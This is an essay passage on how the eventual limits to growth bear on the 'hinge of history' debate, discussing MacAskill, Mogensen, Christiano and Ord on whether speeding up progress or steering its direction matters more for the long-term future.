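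Mathematics is the clearest case of a subject that can never be finished. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, leaves some true statements unprovable. Mathematicians would also keep needing new methods. For example, the busy beaver problem asks how long the simplest computer programs of a given size can run before they stop, and no single algorithm can find the answer for every size. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that the answer for one kind of five-state machine is 47,176,870 steps.

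Mathematical discovery could continue forever without producing endless useful technology. Computers have calculated more than 100 trillion digits of π, but about 40 are enough to work out the circumference of the observable universe to within the width of a hydrogen atom. The later digits are new knowledge, but no engineer needs them. Some mathematics finds unexpected uses, as number theory did in cryptography, so nobody can say in advance which theorems will stay useless. Still, a machine of fixed size can take only finitely many forms, so new theorems can't improve it beyond the best of those forms.

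Much of technology lies between these extremes, because the possible designs are finite in number but too many for anyone to search completely. Chemists often estimate that about 10^60 molecules are small enough and of the right kind to be drugs. A laboratory that tested a trillion of them every second for a billion years would get through fewer than one in 10^31. But once doctors have a cheap, safe drug that always cures a disease, a better molecule can add very little. The search then remains worthwhile only if people have other uses for new molecules, so how long useful discovery lasts depends on new purposes, like the new goods in Trammell's account of welfare, as well as on new designs.

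## What an end to growth implies for the importance of our own time

If fast growth can't last long, people who live through it may have an unusual chance to shape everything that follows. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live during "the hinge of history", because the world has never changed so fast and people will soon be able to transform even themselves and their successors. Parfit didn't argue for the claim at length, but MacAskill set out the case for and against it and concluded that it was probably false.

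### From fast growth to influence

MacAskill's argument from growth has four steps:

1. The world economy grows by about 3.5 percent a year, and the atom calculation shows that even 2 percent couldn't last ten thousand years.
2. If civilization lasts a long time, fast growth will therefore take up only a small part of its history.
3. When technology changes fast, people get through the possible inventions sooner. They are then more likely to come across the ones that decide the long-run future, such as AI or an especially dangerous weapon.
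4. So a period of fast growth is likely to be unusually influential.

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected good someone can do at that time by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. He chose this definition to help altruists decide whether to give now or later. At a 5 percent return, money invested for 200 years grows 17,000-fold. If the return is one percentage point above economic growth, the investor's share of the world economy also rises sevenfold. That favours waiting, unless the present offers opportunities that later generations won't have.

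Limits to growth apply to this strategy too. An investor who started with a billionth of the world's wealth, and whose wealth grew one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, would own all of it after about 2,100 years.

MacAskill's definition also takes into account what people know. If a hunter-gatherer could have changed the whole future but had no way of finding this out, they lived at a pivotal time but were not influential in his sense.

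He attaches two caveats to the argument from growth. It doesn't single out this century from others in the next few thousand years, and rapid change makes long-term plans harder to carry out. His own numbers illustrate the first caveat. He says that someone who sees a 10 percent chance that the most influential time is one of fast growth should see at least a 10 percent chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. If that 10 percent is spread evenly over 100 centuries, this century gets a tenth of a percent.

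Superintelligent AI could change this figure a great deal. If it squeezed the rest of the fast growth into a single century, that century would get the whole 10 percent. So the case that our own time is a hinge depends more on how much AI speeds up growth than on the eventual limits.

### Why MacAskill was sceptical

MacAskill's main doubt came from the number of people who may live after us. If there will be a trillion trillion of them, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

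Only extremely strong evidence can overcome such odds. Even with only a hundred trillion future people, the starting probability is 1 in 100 million. To raise that to 1 in 10, the evidence would have to be about 10 million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. That ratio is about 3 for a randomized trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance, and the arguments for a hinge are informal. MacAskill thought it more likely that the reasoning had gone wrong somewhere, as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it.

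He also expected influence to keep rising as knowledge grew. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, saw slavery as natural and couldn't have known how long the future might be. That person would have done more good by leaving money to us than by spending it, and we may be in the same position relative to our descendants.

This depends on discovery continuing. MacAskill accepts that learning will slow and approach a plateau, and that every generation of waiting leaves less of the future to influence. On the previous section's power curve, growth in capability slows to 0.1 percent a year after a century. If influence grew at the same rate as capability, and each year of delay carried a 0.1 percent chance of losing the opportunity, waiting to learn more would stop being worthwhile after about a century, leaving aside investment returns.

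### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's version of the claim differs from Parfit's. Parfit had in mind a time when survival is in doubt. MacAskill takes the claim to mean that we are among the most influential people in a civilization that will one day spread to the stars. Anyone who knew MacAskill's version to be true would see no urgency in preventing extinction this century, because it already implies survival.

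Let *N* be the number of people still to come, in millions, counting those alive now. MacAskill's reasoning might suggest a starting probability of 1/E(*N*), one divided by the expected value of *N*. The correct figure is E(1/*N*), the expected value of 1/*N*, which can be much larger. If there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, that possibility alone adds 0.1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, to the starting probability. This is 13 orders of magnitude larger than one in a million trillion.

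Nearly all of this probability comes from futures that end soon. If the future is long, our chance of being among its million most influential people is still as tiny as MacAskill said. Mogensen's correction therefore supports Parfit's claim that we live in a dangerous time, but it gives little support to the idea that we will be the most influential people in a galactic civilization.

Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but he lists shaping lasting values, for example through religious institutions, among the things people in 1600 could have done directly. Even a clear upward trend in influence might not favour waiting. If a unit of resources did 1 unit of good in 1600 whether someone spent or invested it, and does 10 units either way today, influence has risen tenfold but there is still no reason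 to prefer investing.

### What changed by 2025

In a 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he had come to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by an intelligence explosion. He had earlier been sceptical, reasoning from broad base rates and the steadiness of past progress rather than from the causes at work in a particular case. He had informally compared the two approaches since 2017 and thought that reasoning from causes had produced better predictions about the coronavirus, vaccines, solar power and AI. He regretted not keeping a formal record, and acknowledged that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, don't share many of his views.

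One of his new reasons is also an argument from limits to growth, but over years instead of millennia. Investment in AI is rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. That can happen only once, so he expects unusually fast progress over the next five to ten years. If spending on AI hardware kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would go from 1 percent of the economy to all of it in five years.

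If he is right, the argument from growth does single out the present. But his other caveat becomes more serious, because a faster transition leaves even less time for planning.

### Late inventions and early choices

Step 3 of the argument depends on people making the decisive inventions while growth is fast. If progress is slow but lasts very long, those inventions might come later. On the same power curve, 80 percent of the rise in capability comes after the first century of superintelligence, so a decisive invention that was equally likely at any point in the rise would probably also come after that century.

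A long tail of discovery makes it less likely that the decisive invention is near, but the first century would still be more likely to contain it than any later one. The second century would bring only 1.4 percent of the rise, and later centuries even less.

An early choice could also matter more than all the later inventions. A civilization could go extinct with only 1 percent of the technology it would otherwise have developed, and never get the rest. An early choice could also have permanent effects if the first people to control superintelligent AI used it to fix their own values permanently, which MacAskill calls value lock-in.

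The end of growth does not by itself make a choice irreversible. For most of history the economy hardly grew, but governments, religions and borders still changed. People living after growth ends could still rewrite their laws or redistribute their wealth. The end of discovery might make this harder, because no new technology would threaten those in power. But if no choice had yet been made irreversible, the stability of a world without growth would help people who make long-term plans, and they might have more influence than we do.

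Another reason MacAskill gives for thinking the present is influential is that civilization is still small. A given sum of money is a larger share of the world economy now than it would be of an interstellar one, and people can communicate with nearly everyone else almost instantly. An early end to growth would weaken this reason. If the economy levelled off at ten times its present size, the same sum would still have a tenth of its present share, far more than in an economy trillions of times larger.

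In *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) consider six definitions of the hinge and propose a seventh. They find that none fully meets all three of their criteria, which are putting human agency at the centre, mattering for decisions and having implications for resources. They recommend concentrating on specific risks, since a danger can justify strong action whether or not ours is the most important time in history. This seems right as practical advice, but anyone choosing between spending and saving still has to compare present opportunities with future ones.

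### Christiano on speed and direction

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses limits to growth to question a popular argument for promoting progress. The argument is that scientific, economic and social progress have made life much better, so contributing to further progress must be among the most valuable things anyone can do. Christiano agrees if we count only people living in the next century, or perhaps the next five centuries, and he thinks society underestimates these benefits.

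The distant future is different because progress must eventually slow to almost nothing. Our remote descendants will live in a world he calls "saturated", with much the same technology whether it arrived early or late. If the world of 1800 had magically turned into the world of 1900, people in the nineteenth century would have had better lives. After that, the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner.

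Christiano therefore thinks the direction of progress matters roughly ten times as much as its speed. By direction he means how fast some kinds of progress go relative to others, especially whether people learn to solve problems faster than they create them. Almost everything that could permanently ruin the future comes from human technology, so speeding up all progress equally would bring the dangers forward along with the means of coping with them. He would rather see better understanding of where AI is heading, or better decision-making in institutions, than faster AI.

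A commenter replied that the timing of some dangers, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and perhaps aliens, does not depend on technological progress, and that a more advanced civilization would be better prepared for them. If the chance of such an event is 0.01 percent a year and progress continues for another 1,000 years, there is a roughly 10 percent chance that one will strike while the level of technology can still make the difference.

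Christiano answered that the length of the period doesn't matter. Getting ahead by one year avoids only one year's risk, which he put at less than 0.01 percent for natural disasters and aliens together. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* cites fossil evidence that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 1,000 per century, or 0.001 percent a year. Christiano added that preparing for particular disasters would almost certainly achieve more than speeding up everything. Cutting this year's natural risk by 1 percent would, on the commenter's assumptions, do about as much good as speeding up overall progress by 1 percent for a year, and it should be far easier.

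His answer works well for natural disasters, but human-made dangers can also build up with time. If nuclear weapons create some risk of war every year until better institutions or defences remove it, faster progress towards those improvements shortens the exposure. Faster progress reduces total exposure to risks that build up with time, but not to risks that come with each new invention.

Other commenters said a year's head start would also add a year in the saturated world, which might be enormously better than the present, and would let civilization reach slightly more of the universe. Christiano agreed in principle but thought the gain too small to matter much. The reachable universe shrinks so slowly that cutting the risk of extinction by one in five billion would make up for a year's delay in setting out.

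### Ord's model of a one-year advance

Ord imagines a burst of progress that permanently puts science, the economy, institutions and morals one year ahead of where they would have been. The value of the additional year at the end depends on how humanity's history ends. The end might have a fixed date, as when the Sun burns out or an asteroid strikes, or it might depend on progress, for example if people always destroy themselves soon after discovering a certain weapon.

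The table shows a history with six years left, in which the value of each year rises from 1 to a plateau of 10. Getting a year ahead means skipping the year worth 1.

| Case | Value of each remaining year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No advance | 1, 2, 4, 8, 10, 10 | 35 |
| One year ahead, same end date | 2, 4, 8, 10, 10, 10 | 44 |
| One year ahead, end comes a year earlier | 2, 4, 8, 10, 10 | 34 |

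If the end date is fixed, people trade a year at the present level for an extra year at the final level and gain 9. If the end comes a year earlier, they lose the present year and gain nothing. Ord compares this loss to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving.

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives the general formulas. If the value of a year is *v*₀ now and *v*_τ at the end, an advance of δ years changes the total by approximately

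(*v*_τ − *v*₀) × δ if the end date is fixed

−*v*₀ × δ if the end moves forward by the same amount

Neither formula depends on how long the future lasts. With a plateau at 10, the gain is 9 whether the plateau lasts two years or a billion. By contrast, a change that made every year on a million-year plateau 0.1 percent better would be worth 10,000. Improving the values that guide humanity before they become locked in might have such an effect. The improvement would count only if nobody would have made it later, which Ord considers a serious difficulty for many proposals.

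### If there is no plateau

When value keeps rising until the end, the final year is worth more, and so is an advance. Ord's formula gives the following results if humanity has a million years left and the end date is fixed.

| Path of yearly value | Gain from a one-year advance, as a share of the future's total value |
|---|---|
| Early rise to a long plateau | 1 in a million |
| Linear growth | 2 in a million |
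| Cubic growth | 4 in a million |
| Exponential growth at 2 percent | 2 in 100 |

If value grows exponentially at 2 percent a year, getting a year ahead makes every future year, and therefore the whole future, 2 percent better. But the earlier arguments about matter and energy make it very implausible that such growth could last a million years. On the slower growth paths, progress never stops, but getting a year ahead is worth only slightly more than it would be if progress reached a plateau.

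Ord similarly argues that, for a species with a million years ahead of it, advancing everything by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving the dangers of the near future. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve, because advancing everything by a year might take about as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

If advancing progress by a year also brings the end a year closer, people lose one year at the present level, whether value would have levelled off or grown exponentially. Economists often miss this problem because their models continue forever, so there is always more future value to bring forward. Ord likens such models to a Ponzi scheme in which the debt never comes due.

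Nobody knows which kind of end is more likely, but an advance can be worthwhile on average even if an end at a fixed date is unlikely. In the six-year example, a 10 percent chance of gaining 9 balances a 90 percent chance of losing 1. If the final years were a thousand times as good as the present, a 0.1 percent chance of a fixed end would be enough to balance the expected loss. A very high plateau is therefore a reason to favour faster progress, but it matters little compared with the chance of never reaching the plateau.

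### When progress speeds up unevenly

Ord doesn't conclude that progress is bad. In his model, all areas advance equally, and he points out that speeding up some more than others could change both how good the future is and how long it lasts. If a uniform advance were harmful but faster moral and institutional progress were good, then advancing only the other areas would be worse than the uniform advance. That might justify delaying some science and technology.

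The commenter who raised external dangers doubted that anyone could apply this. He argued that people know how to speed up progress, but that there are few examples of successful attempts to steer it, and that it is hard to know which direction is better. Christiano thought that work on institutions, human cognition and decision-making had succeeded before and could do so again. The doubt is reasonable for fields such as basic physics, where a discovery may have both harmful and protective uses, but less persuasive for measures aimed at a known danger.

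Superintelligent AI would probably change the direction of progress whether or not anyone intended it to. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers AI that could drive a century of technological progress in about a decade. In the interview, MacAskill expected mathematics and computer science to move fastest, and physical experiments and drug trials to lag. Human decision-making and political institutions would not keep pace. If the events of the past century had been compressed into ten years, he said, the bombing of Hiroshima would have come three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day.

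He recommends slowing the intelligence explosion, and suggests that economic growth of about 10 percent a year might be a good pace. Another response is to use AI to speed up the areas that would otherwise fall behind, for instance by giving governments better advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn against leaving every problem to future AI systems. The challenges they list include AI-enabled autocracies and races to seize resources in space, where the first to act might settle the outcome before better advice is available.
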